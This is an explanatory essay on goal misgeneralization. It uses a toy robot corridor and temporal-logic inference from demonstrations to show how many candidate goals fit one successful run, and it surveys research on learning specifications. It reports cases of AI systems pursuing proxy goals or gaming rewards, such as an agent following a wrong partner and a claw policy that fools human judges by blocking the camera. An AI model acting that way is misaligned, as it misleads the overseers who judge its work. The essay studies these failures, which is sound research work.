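# Ambiguous temporal goals inferred from demonstrations as a small model of goal misgeneralization

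## Temporal formulas, demonstrations and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A small example shows the ambiguity behind it. A person steers a robot once down a narrow corridor. The robot picks up a key, switches on a lamp and leaves through the exit, and the person marks the run as a success. The task may have been to fetch the key, to light the corridor, to leave, or to do all three in that order. All of these fit the run, so someone who has seen only the run has no basis for choosing among them. In a second corridor, where the lamp is in a side room, these goals require different routes.

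The corridor is useful because a computer can list every such description, provided the language for writing them is small enough. Nobody can do that for the goals a neural network might have picked up. The language here is a temporal logic, which can express what happens and in what order.

### Traces and two operators

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is at the exit". A trace records which propositions held at each step of one run. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite trace as a sequence π₀ … πₙ₋₁, where πᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. If a stands for picking up the key, b for switching on the lamp and c for passing the exit, the robot's run is the trace {a}, {b}, {c}, or abc for short. The short form works only if exactly one event happens at each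 step, which Chiariello and colleagues describe as a common assumption in business process analysis.

Turning camera images into a's and b's is a separate problem. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) taught a robot to set a dinner table. They assume a known "labeling function" that maps each physical state to the propositions true in it. In the corridor, someone has likewise decided beforehand that keys, lamps and exits are the things to record.

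A temporal formula is a logical formula about the order and occurrence of events in a trace. The formulas here are written in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits to a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. Its grammar has "not", "and", "next" and "until", and the other operators are shorthand for combinations of these. Two of these shorthands are enough for the corridor.

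"Eventually p", written F p, holds on a trace if p is true at some step. F b holds on abc, because the lamp comes on at the second step, but fails on ac. That failure is final because the trace has ended. On an infinite trace, no finite run of steps without the lamp coming on would refute F b.

"p before q", written ¬q W p, means that q does not happen until p has. The W stands for "weak until", and the formula holds in either of two situations:

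- q never happens at all, or
- p happens at some step, and q happens at no earlier step.

So "b before c" holds on abc and fails on acb, where the robot leaves before lighting the lamp. It also holds on the one-step trace a, where the robot picks up the key and stops, because the robot never leaves. The formula is easy to misread, since it requires neither the lamp nor the exit and only forbids leaving first. Someone who wants the robot to light the lamp and then leave needs both F c and "b before c". Together they require the robot to leave, but only after lighting the lamp, so the request does not need to include F b.

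On its own, the formula ¬q W p also permits p and q at the same step, but the rule of one event per step excludes that case. Chiariello and colleagues list the same formula under the name Precedence in Declare, a language of ready-made rules for business processes.

### When a formula fits a demonstration

A demonstration is a trace of a run known to have succeeded at the task. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) call a formula consistent with a sample of good and bad traces if every good trace satisfies it and every bad trace violates it. Demonstrations are all good traces, so a formula is consistent with a set of demonstrations if every demonstration satisfies it.

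The single demonstration abc is consistent with the formulas F a, F b and F c, and with "a before b", "a before c" and "b before c". It rules out the reversed orders. For example, "b before a" is false because the key came before the lamp. Each consistent formula is a candidate goal, and the set of these formulas is called the version space. Shah, Li and Shah describe the same ambiguity in setting a dinner table. A learner who sees the teacher put down the dishes before the cutlery cannot tell whether the order is a social convention or a coincidence.

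Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call learning without bad traces ill-posed, because the formula "true", which every trace satisfies, fits any set of demonstrations and conveys nothing. At the other extreme, a description that admits only the demonstrated traces would have the robot repeat abc forever. The learner needs a criterion besides the data to choose a description between these extremes. A preference for short formulas is the obvious candidate, but Neider and Gavran point out that several formulas with different meanings can tie for shortest. In the corridor, for example, F a, F b and F c are equally short, and all three fit.

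### Policy, reward and training distribution

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment by trial and error, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, according to a rule the designer wrote. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its numerical weights. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each one occurs. If every training corridor has its lamp on the only path to the exit, a corridor with its lamp in a side room lies outside the distribution.

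The reward rule scores behaviour in the situations that training happens to include. The training algorithm keeps whatever scored well there, without anyone writing the goal into the weights.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe an agent trained on a reward R and then placed in an environment that differs from training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward there because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward" R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

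"Acts capably" and "appears to optimize" need a test, and they borrow one from earlier work by Orseau and others. Take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and compare two explanations of it. On one, τ comes from an agent that is after some reward:

A(τ) = Σ over rewards R of P(τ | R) × (prior weight of R)

On the other, τ comes from a device, a fixed rule for acting that aims at nothing:

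D(τ) = Σ over devices d of P(τ | d) × (prior weight of d)

A common choice for P(τ | R) makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a grid of squares small enough to compute both sums. A policy that walked reliably to the square where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one path and got stuck when its starting square moved had a probability of about 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so the comparison of A and D detects goal-directedness, and the low reward is needed to show that the goal is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that outside such toy cases the sums quickly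 become impossible to compute and that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to write down.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task well there with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. They offer this definition as provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it can be interpreted as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

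The two definitions differ in scope and in what they require of the model. Shah and colleagues cover any learning system, including a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, whereas Langosco and colleagues define the term only for reinforcement learning. More importantly, Shah and colleagues also require that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose the task is to light the lamp and then leave, but the lamp in the new corridor is at the top of a ladder that the robot has never learned to climb. The robot walks to the exit without lighting it. Its reward is low and its behaviour is clearly directed at something, so this is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. Shah and colleagues' definition excludes it because the robot lacks a needed capability. The stricter definition seems better here, since a robot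 that cannot climb would have failed even with the right goal.

Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. Both attribute goals based on behaviour, and Shah and colleagues add that several goals may be consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting, just as several candidate formulas are consistent with abc.

### Two other ways to fail

A capability failure is incompetent behaviour in a new environment, whatever the goal. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which they trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed its new partner.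 It kept collecting penalties, which it could observe, and scored worse than if it had done nothing.

The distinction is hard to apply in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes a system that learned to judge a tumour malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. The system pursues the wrong target competently, which makes it bad at detecting cancer, and most people would call that incompetence. Which label applies depends on the task used to measure competence.

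However, capability failures and goal misgeneralization need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the outcomes of its actions and one predicting the reward. Better predictions of outcomes should fix capability failures. But if the reward model is skewed, they can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

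A badly written reward is a separate problem. Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designer wants. They give the example of a policy that was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw. Human judges watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like a grasp, so the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball.

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell the cases apart, which is to apply the training reward to the bad behaviour. The claw scores highly, so the reward is at fault. An agent with a misgeneralized goal, by contrast, scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the cases by their feedback, which is incorrect when the reward is at fault and underspecified when the goal misgeneralizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,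 2026) lists the two as separate ways a system can become misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that they can also occur together, when a designer writes an imperfect goal and the system then generalizes badly from it.

### Which part stands for which

The corridor can serve as a model of neural training only if each of its parts has a counterpart there.

| Formula inference | In the corridor | Training a neural agent |
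|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The trace abc | Training episodes that earned high reward |
| Candidate goals | F a, F c, "b before c" and every other formula that fits abc | Every goal whose competent pursuit would have earned high reward in training |
| Selection rule | For instance, "take the shortest formula" | The inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, plus chance |
| Planner | The program that finds a route satisfying the chosen formula | The agent's capabilities, such as steering round obstacles |
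| New environment | A corridor with the lamp in a side room | Situations outside the training distribution |

The row on demonstrations is the loosest fit. A neural agent generates its own episodes, including bad ones, and the low reward on those provides information that a set of pure successes lacks. How much this helps depends on the environment. Suppose the robot is rewarded for lighting the lamp and then leaving, in corridors where it cannot reach the exit without tripping the lamp switch. A run that lights the lamp but never leaves earns nothing, which rules out F a (eventually lighting the lamp) as the goal. But no number of failures rules out F c (eventually leaving), because every run that leaves has also lit the lamp.

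F c is then a proxy goal, a candidate that agrees with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this agreement exactly. An environment is ambiguous between two objectives over a set of training conditions if both objectives have the same optimal policies under each of those conditions. This ambiguity causes a problem when, under some condition outside the set, every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very poorly on the intended goal.

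"Inductive bias" in the third row means whatever makes a learner prefer one candidate over others that fit the data equally well. In formula inference, a person specifies this preference explicitly, while in a neural network it follows from the architecture and the training algorithm, to which Shah and colleagues add random effects such as the initial weights. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. They think most real problems meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on the inductive bias.

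As for the last row, many new environments are harmless. In a corridor twice as long, with the key, lamp and exit still on the path, the robot walks the same way under F c as under the intended goal. The two goals can be told apart only in a separating environment, where they lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such environments distinguishing levels and describes the dangerous change as a rise in their share from close to zero in training to close to one in deployment. This shift occurred in experiments by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent ran past a displaced coin to the end of its video-game level.

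Langosco and colleagues have compared goal misgeneralization in neural networks to inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from behaviour which reward it serves. Researchers have long known that the true reward can be unidentifiable in this task. Following Amin and Singh (2016), Langosco and colleagues distinguish rewards that are indistinguishable for a trivial reason, such as one being a rescaled copy of the other, from rewards that differ in substance but for which the observed behaviour happens to be optimal. Goal misgeneralization can arise from the second kind of ambiguity. Temporal formulas have both kinds. Two formulas may express the same condition, in which case no trace could separate them, or they may express different conditions that the observed traces fail to separate. For example, F b and F c both hold on the trace abc, but only F b holds on ab. *Interpretable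 Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) connects formulas to inverse reinforcement learning, holding that inferring a temporal formula from behaviour relates to planning with one much as inverse reinforcement learning relates to reinforcement learning.

In inverse reinforcement learning, and in the corridor, the learner has to guess what the demonstrator wanted. With a neural agent, researchers must also guess what the agent ended up pursuing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* stresses that they have mostly the agent's behaviour to go on, whereas they can print out the formula the corridor robot chose.

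## Listing every goal that fits the demonstrations

For the corridor robot, a computer can list the entire version space, the set of candidate goals that fit its one demonstration. A person first chooses which propositions to record and then chooses a formula language. The computer tests every formula in that language and discards any that fail on a demonstration. It then merges formulas that have the same meaning, so that each goal appears only once.

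The testing and merging are mechanical. What ends up on the list depends mostly on the two choices that come before them.

### Choosing propositions and a language

A goal about something nobody recorded cannot appear on the list. Suppose the person in the corridor wanted the robot to shut the door behind it. If only a (picks up the key), b (switches on the lamp) and c (passes the exit) were recorded, no formula can express that goal, and nothing in the output shows that it is missing. But each additional proposition recorded also adds goals that fit the run by accident.

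Some methods must also learn what the propositions refer to. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, treat each proposition as a region of space whose boundaries the learner has to find. In one test, a quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting the building. Given one flight, the method returned a formula that treated one of the three regions as the obstacle, because the flight did not determine which of the four regions, counting the building, stood on the ground. Given two or more flights, it recovered the right formula.

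Each goal in the corridor language is a conjunction, meaning constraints joined by "and". The nine available constraints are F a, F b, F c, and the six orderings of the form "p before q". Shah, Li and Shah's table-setting robot uses a template with the same two kinds of constraint, events that must eventually happen and orders between those events, plus conditions that must always hold.

The language has no prohibitions ("never touch the lamp"), no alternatives ("take the key or light the lamp") and no way to count steps. It also allows only one reading of "a, then b", namely "a before b". A richer language could include F(a ∧ F b), which means that the robot picks up the key and switches on the lamp at some later point. That formula holds on the trace bab, where the robot switches on the lamp, fetches the key and switches on the lamp again. The formula "a before b" fails on bab because the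 lamp came on before the robot had the key. Both formulas hold on abc, so the demonstration does not distinguish them, but only "a before b" is on the corridor's list.

### From 512 conjunctions to 40 goals

Nine constraints give 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions, including the empty one, which is always true. A conjunction holds on a run exactly when each of its constraints does, so the computer needs to test only the nine constraints. The run abc satisfies all of them except the three reversed orderings. Any subset of the other six fits the demonstration, so 2⁶ = 64 conjunctions remain.

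Many of these are the same goal in different words. For instance, F c with "b before c" already requires the lamp, so adding F b to the pair changes nothing. Four implications of this kind account for all the merging:

- F b and "a before b" give F a.
- F c and "a before c" give F a.
- F c and "b before c" give F b.
- "a before b" and "b before c" give "a before c".

All four follow because F p means that p happens before the run ends, and every run ends. If F c and "b before c" both hold, the lamp comes before the exit and the exit comes before the end, so the lamp comes before the end.

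A computer can merge the conjunctions without using these rules. The nine constraints depend only on the order in which events first occur, and three events allow sixteen such orders, including the empty one, in which nothing happens. The computer records which of the sixteen orders each conjunction permits, then merges conjunctions that permit the same ones, leaving forty distinct goals.

| Ordering constraints in the goal | Distinct goals | Of these, goals that require reaching the exit |
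|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| a before b | 6 | 3 |
| a before c | 6 | 2 |
| b before c | 6 | 2 |
| a before b, a before c | 5 | 2 |
| a before c, b before c | 5 | 1 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 15 |

The row for "a before b" shows how the numbers arise. With no ordering, there are eight ways to choose which events must happen. If the key has to come before the lamp, requiring the lamp also requires the key. The two choices that require the lamp but not the key are then equivalent to the two that require both, which leaves six distinct goals. There is no row for "a before b" with "b before c" alone, because these two imply the third ordering. The strictest goal, "key, then lamp, then exit", has the most equivalent forms, with eight of the 64 conjunctions expressing it.

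The count of 40 assumes that a robot may do nothing at all. If every run had to contain at least one of the three events, two more pairs of goals would become equivalent and the total would be 38. For example, if the key must come before both the lamp and the exit, then any run with an event in it must include picking up the key.

The list also grows quickly. With a fourth event at the end of the corridor, 1,024 conjunctions would fit the corresponding run, and they would express 357 different goals.

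### Fifteen goals and one walk

Suppose the person in the corridor wanted the robot to pick up the key and then leave. In the formula language this is F c with "a before c", which requires the key but not the lamp. This intended goal is one of the 40.

A planner finds the shortest walk that satisfies each goal, which shows what the robot would do if it had that goal. In the original corridor, where the key and the lamp are on the only path to the exit, this gives four possible results. Seven goals require no event, so the robot stays where it is. Seven require only the key, so the robot stops at the key. Eleven require the lamp but not the exit, so the robot stops at the lamp. The other fifteen require the exit, and the shortest walk there passes the key and then the lamp. That walk satisfies every ordering on the list, so all fifteen goals produce the same behaviour.

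The fifteen include plain F c, the intended goal, the strict "key, then lamp, then exit", and even F c with "a before b", which requires neither the key nor the lamp. A robot with any of these goals would pass the test in this corridor, however many times the person ran it. The goals lead to different behavior only where the robot can reach the exit by other routes, as in an open room.

### Searching languages too large to list

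The corridor language is small by design. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) give a bound on the growth of a general language with "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or", but no negation. They measure a formula's size by counting its operators and letters, so F(a ∧ F b) has size five. With three events, the language contains at most 32ᵏ formulas of size up to k, which is about 34 million for size five. Their simplest algorithm builds formulas in order of size and stores whether each one holds from each position of each trace. It then evaluates longer formulas using the stored results for their parts. This enumeration is practical only for short formulas.

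Neider and Gavran avoid enumeration by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of conditions. They represent the unknown formula as a diagram with n nodes. Each node is labeled with an event or an operator, and operator nodes point to the parts they apply to. Some variables record each node's label and pointers, and others record whether the part of the formula at a given node is true at a given step of a given trace. The conditions relate these variables so that any solution gives a formula of size n that fits the data. Their method starts with n = 1 and raises n until the solver finds a solution, so the resulting formula is as small as possible.

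Without bad traces, this search finds very little. Given only the demonstration abc, it would stop at n = 1 with the formula "a", meaning that the robot picks up the key at the first step. At size two it would find F a, F b and F c, but also "next b", a goal about exact timing that the corridor language leaves out. The solver can keep supplying formulas, so in principle it can list the candidates. However, each new formula only has to be written differently from the earlier ones, so the solver could return all eight versions of "key, then lamp, then exit" as separate answers.

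The method also scales poorly with the amount of data. In tests on 192 artificial samples, the solver frequently ran out of time when a sample's traces totaled more than about 2,000 steps. A second algorithm by the same researchers solves small pieces of the data and combines the results in a decision tree. It never timed out in its standard setting, but it does not guarantee the smallest formula, and its formulas were on average 1.41 times as long.

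*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) stays closer to the corridor method because it fixes a pool of candidates in advance. A robot moves on a grid of coloured tiles, already knowing that it must reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. From five demonstrations, it has to infer that after stepping in blue water it must also dry off on a brown tile before recharging. A short grammar generates candidate rules requiring that something has been true at every step so far, or at least once, including rules of the form "if this, then that". Removing candidates that could never be true left 930, among them the right rule and oddities such as a requirement to be wet before entering lava.

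They then used a SAT solver to work out which candidates imply which others. In the corridor, "key, then lamp, then exit" implies "leave", because every run that satisfies the strict goal also satisfies the loose one. When several nested candidates fit the same demonstrations, their scoring rule favours the strictest, so the program can skip most of the looser ones. It found the drying rule in about 95 seconds and had to calculate the chance that random actions would satisfy a candidate, which is the slow step, for only 172 of the 930. The implications do not depend on the layout of the grid, so the researchers could reuse them in a new environment with the same colours.

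Making that map is the bottleneck. A pool of 930 candidates has about 432,000 pairs to compare. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) considered every reward machine of a given size. A reward machine is a small automaton that gives rewards based on what has happened so far. Even their small problems produced millions of candidates and so trillions of pairs, which they estimated would take weeks or months to compare. They therefore search only part of the space, starting from a random machine, changing it a little at a time, and keeping the best one they find.

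This returns one candidate and no information about the others that fit equally well. Topper and colleagues then trained an agent on each inferred reward and found that it did at least as well as the demonstrator. But they ran each agent in the same grid world as the demonstrations. All fifteen corridor goals would pass such a test, so the result shows that the method finds a goal that fits the demonstrations, but it is weak evidence that the method finds the right one.

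### What an efficient demonstrator gives away

So far the learner has used a demonstration only to check whether the run satisfies a formula. But people rarely do more work than a task requires, so the learner can also use the effort in a run as evidence about the goal. Someone who wanted only the key would not have steered the robot all the way to the exit.

Chou and colleagues work out how much this clue is worth. They assume that the demonstrator minimises some cost, such as path length, while satisfying a formula that the learner does not know. They then compare two sets of formulas that the learner cannot tell apart:

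- Under mere feasibility, the demonstrator satisfies the formula but may have chosen a wasteful overall plan. Every formula that the demonstration satisfies stays in the set, including trivial ones that are always true.
- Under global optimality, no cheaper run would have satisfied the formula. A formula drops out of the set as soon as a cheaper run satisfies it.

The second set always lies inside the first. Chou and colleagues also define a series of conditions between the two, called spec-optimality. Roughly, the learner checks each region the demonstrator visited or avoided. If the opposite choice could have made the run more efficient, the formula must require that visit or avoidance. Testing more of these choices together makes the condition stricter, and they prove that a stricter condition never admits more formulas.

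In the corridor, all 40 goals survive if the learner assumes only that the walk satisfied the goal. If it also assumes the person took the shortest walk that would do so, it can rule out the 25 goals that a robot could satisfy by stopping early, which leaves 15. Assuming efficiency can't narrow these further, because picking up the key and lighting the lamp take no extra steps. The result also depends on what the learner takes for granted. If it already knew, for some reason separate from the task, that every run must end at the exit, then walking there would give no evidence about the goal, and all 64 conjunctions would survive.

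Chou and colleagues' algorithm uses this clue to generate its own bad traces. It proposes the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations, and a planner looks for a more efficient run that satisfies it. If the planner finds one, the proposal must be wrong, since an efficient demonstrator would have taken that run. The algorithm records the run as a bad trace and tries again. With the corridor's constraints it might propose "true", which a robot satisfies by standing still, then F a, which it satisfies by stopping at the key, then F b, and finally F c. No walk shorter than the demonstration reaches the exit, so the algorithm stops and returns F c. This is the shortest formula that makes the demonstration optimal, as the algorithm guarantees, but it isn't the intended goal.

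The same thing happened in one of their experiments. A simulated robot had to go to a mug, then to a coffee machine, then to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned to avoid the obstacles, to reach the coffee machine and the goal, and to visit the mug before the coffee machine. It did not learn that the coffee machine came before the goal, because the best route on that floor plan was equally long with or without this rule. Both formulas were in the set, so the algorithm could have returned either. On a second floor plan, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, which made the route longer than going to the goal first. With both demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the full formula, since an ordering rule can be inferred only where obeying it makes the route longer.

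A robot arm that had to fill a cup and deliver it to a customer shows the reverse. Both human demonstrations happened to pass through a region where the arm could have handed over the cup, but the learned formula did not include that region. Chou and colleagues explain that passing through it did not add to the trajectory's cost and that the algorithm looks for short formulas. Leaving the region out was correct here. For the same reasons, the algorithm would leave out the lamp in the corridor, whether or not the person cared about it.

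### How hard the search is

These methods are limited partly by the difficulty of the problem itself. Mascle and colleagues show that for many languages it is NP-complete to decide whether some formula of at most a given size holds on every good trace and fails on every bad one. A computer can quickly check a proposed formula, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

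The problem's difficulty depends on which operators the language has. Combining "eventually" with "and" makes it NP-complete, even with only three kinds of event, as in the corridor. So does combining "next" with "and", "next" with "or", or "always" with "or". With only "eventually" and "or", and a fixed set of events, the problem is easy.

Mascle and colleagues leave out "until", the operator that orderings such as "p before q" depend on. In *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) include it along with all the other usual operators, and prove that the problem is still NP-hard by translating a standard logic puzzle into traces. Each clause of the puzzle becomes a trace in which the same few propositions hold at every step. The size limit leaves room for one choice per variable, so a formula that fits the traces within the limit gives a solution to the puzzle.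 The difficulty comes from choosing the right few propositions out of many, and it would remain even without any reasoning about time.

These results concern good and bad traces together. A learner faces the hard problem as soon as it has bad traces to exclude, including the ones that Chou and colleagues' algorithm generates for itself. In the corridor, for example, choosing the fewest constraints that rule out a given list of bad runs is an instance of the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest collection that contains at least one member of every set on a list. Mascle and colleagues start two of their proofs from this problem. With six constraints a computer can try all 64 selections, but each added constraint doubles the number. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and SAT solvers often do much better. But listing every candidate goal, rather than finding one short formula,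 is realistic only for languages about as small as the corridor's.

### When the trace itself may be wrong

All of these methods assume that the recorded events are accurate, but a sensor might miss the lamp coming on or register the exit too early. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for such errors by replacing each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k places, where one difference is one proposition switched on or off at one step. Their program searches for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace in each group. It can also allow a set fraction of groups to have no trace that fits.

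Fahim and colleagues give the example of the two-step trace {a}, {b} with k = 1. Its group contains the trace itself, two traces with one event missing, and two with one event added. They report that on corrupted traces their method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method does. However, the user has to supply k, and a large value makes the data less informative.

In the corridor, three events and three steps allow nine possible single errors, so the group for abc contains ten traces, the original and nine with one error. If no errors are allowed, 64 of the 512 conjunctions fit the demonstration, and allowing one error raises this to 268. Some of the added conjunctions contradict the record, such as those that include "b before a". They fit because the lamp might have come on at the first step, together with the key, and the sensor might have missed it.

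## How a learner picks one formula from the list

Forty goals fit the robot's walk down the corridor, and fifteen remain if the learner assumes that the person took no unnecessary steps. A planner usually needs one formula, though some can work with several at once. Most learning methods return a single formula or rank the candidates, using length, strictness or probability. The intended goal is still to pick up the key and then leave (F c with "a before c"), and the lamp does not matter.

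### The shortest formula

Among the formulas that every demonstration satisfies, this rule chooses the φ with the smallest size |φ|, again counted in operators and letters.

In the corridor language, a search by increasing formula size, like Neider and Gavran's, immediately returns "true", and the robot stays at the entrance.

If the learner excludes "true", the smallest remaining candidates are F a, F b and F c, which have two symbols each, while an ordering such as "a before b" takes four. The solver returns whichever of the three smallest formulas it happens to find. None of them is the intended goal, which takes seven symbols.

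More successful demonstrations can't rule out F c, because every run in which the robot takes the key and then leaves is also a run in which it leaves. Only a run that the person marked as a failure could do that, such as one where the robot left without the key.

Short formulas are attractive because they have little room for accidental details of the demonstrations. F c correctly leaves out the lamp, but it leaves out the key for the same reason.

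### The tightest formula

Roy and colleagues look for the formula that permits as little as possible beyond the demonstrations. Their learner takes a set of demonstrations and a size limit n, and returns a formula φ that meets two conditions:

- every demonstration satisfies φ, and |φ| ≤ n;
- no other formula that meets the first condition admits only some of the traces that φ admits, and no others.

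The method compares formulas by set inclusion, so a formula that admits four traces is tighter than one that admits eleven only if its four are among the eleven. Several formulas can therefore be tightest at once, and the method returns one of them.

If formulas have no size limit, the corridor language has a single tightest one, which joins all six constraints that hold on abc. It means "key, then lamp, then exit", and abc is the only trace without repeated events that satisfies it. A more expressive language would also fix the timing of each event.

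The formula the learner returns depends heavily on the size limit. Suppose the limit counts constraints. With a limit of one, there are six candidates and none is tighter than another. With a limit of two, seven of the fifteen possible pairs are tightest, and the intended goal is one of the seven. With a limit of three, the learner returns the full order, because F c, "a before b" and "b before c" are enough to force it. The person who sets the limit has no way of knowing that two is the useful number, and even with that limit the learner might return one of the other six pairs.

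One of the two algorithms that Roy and colleagues give for temporal formulas keeps a list of forbidden traces. It starts from "true" and uses a solver to find another formula that fits the demonstrations and admits no forbidden trace. If the new formula is strictly tighter, it replaces the old one, and the algorithm forbids a trace that only the old one admitted. If the new formula admits a trace that the current one excludes, the algorithm forbids that trace and keeps the current formula. In the corridor, it might move from "true" to F c, forbidding ab, then to the intended goal, forbidding bc, and then to the full order, forbidding ac. It continues past the intended goal because that goal admits ac, which the demonstrations never showed.

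Chou and colleagues' algorithm also generates its own bad traces, but it forbids a run only if that run would have taken the demonstrator less effort than the one demonstrated. Roy and colleagues assume nothing about the demonstrator, so any trace not yet seen could be a bad one.

A good argument for erring on this side is that the full order implies every other goal on the corridor's list, so a robot that achieves it has also achieved the intended goal, whichever of the forty that was. If the person later succeeds by taking the key and leaving without lighting the lamp, the full order no longer fits, which exposes the mistake. However, the robot must make a detour whenever the lamp is out of the way, and it cannot finish its task if the lamp is missing. The argument fails if the intended goal is not on the list.

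No rule of this kind is right for every task. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold showing that for some classes of models, including temporal formulas, a learner cannot be sure of ever identifying the exact model from good examples alone.

The two algorithms were tested on twelve common patterns, such as "p never happens" and "once q happens, p holds from then on". For each pattern, they received 10,000 generated good traces of ten steps and could use formulas of size up to ten. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as strict as the true one in five of the twelve cases. The other, which collects forbidden traces, did so in three.

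Those figures are hard to read as recovery rates because "at least as strict" includes formulas that are too strict. On this test, "key, then lamp, then exit" would count as a success for the intended goal in the corridor. In the other cases, the learned formula allowed traces that the true one forbids. The limits on size and running time may account for some of those cases, since two of the twelve true formulas, as written, have more than ten parts. The traces probably varied enough, because they came from the formula alone and no corridor restricted them.

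The second test, on 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, had no true formula to compare the learned ones with. The learned formulas included "either the drone always glides or it never glides" and "a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll". These may describe how the drone has to fly, or only how it flew in these simulations.

### The most probable formula

A Bayesian learner gives each formula a prior probability, before seeing any demonstrations, and then updates it:

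P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ P(φ) × P(demonstrations | φ)

The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ were the goal. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, apply this to the template of "always", "eventually" and "before" constraints that the table-setting robot used. (The first author is Ankit Shah, who also worked on that robot. The Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization* is someone else.)

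The prior is a program that generates random formulas. It includes each "eventually" constraint with probability 0.8. For the orderings, one version of the program shuffles the events into a sequence and cuts it after each event with probability 0.3. Events within a piece must happen in that order, with no required order between pieces.

The likelihood depends on N, the number of constraints in the formula. Each constraint can be true or false on a trace, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so each demonstration that satisfies a formula multiplies that formula's score by 2ᴺ. A demonstration that violates the formula multiplies the score by a small constant instead, so a single violation does not eliminate the formula.

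In the corridor, this program generates F c alone with probability 0.8 × 0.2² × 0.09, or about 0.003. It generates the intended goal (F a, F c and "a before c") with probability 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.07, or about 0.009, and the full order, with all six constraints, with probability 0.8³ × 0.082, or about 0.042. The full order therefore starts out nearly five times as probable as the intended goal. Each demonstration of abc multiplies that ratio by eight, because the full order has three more constraints. After five such demonstrations, the full order is about 150,000 times as probable as the intended goal.

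Nothing about the corridor changed between the first walk and the fifth, so this confidence must come from the likelihood.

### Which alternatives count

The factor 2ᴺ is a crude estimate because some constraints imply others. For three events, we can count the traces directly. If no event repeats, there are 16, including those that leave out some or all of the events. F c holds on 11 of them, the intended goal on 4 (ac, abc, acb and bac), and the full order only on abc.

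Suppose a person with a given goal is equally likely to produce any trace that satisfies it. The likelihood of one demonstration is then one divided by the number of traces that satisfy the goal. If the three goals start out equally probable, then after one walk the full order has a probability of 75%, the intended goal 19% and F c 7%. A second identical walk raises the full order to 93%. After n such walks, the full order is 4ⁿ times as probable as the intended goal and 11ⁿ times as probable as F c.

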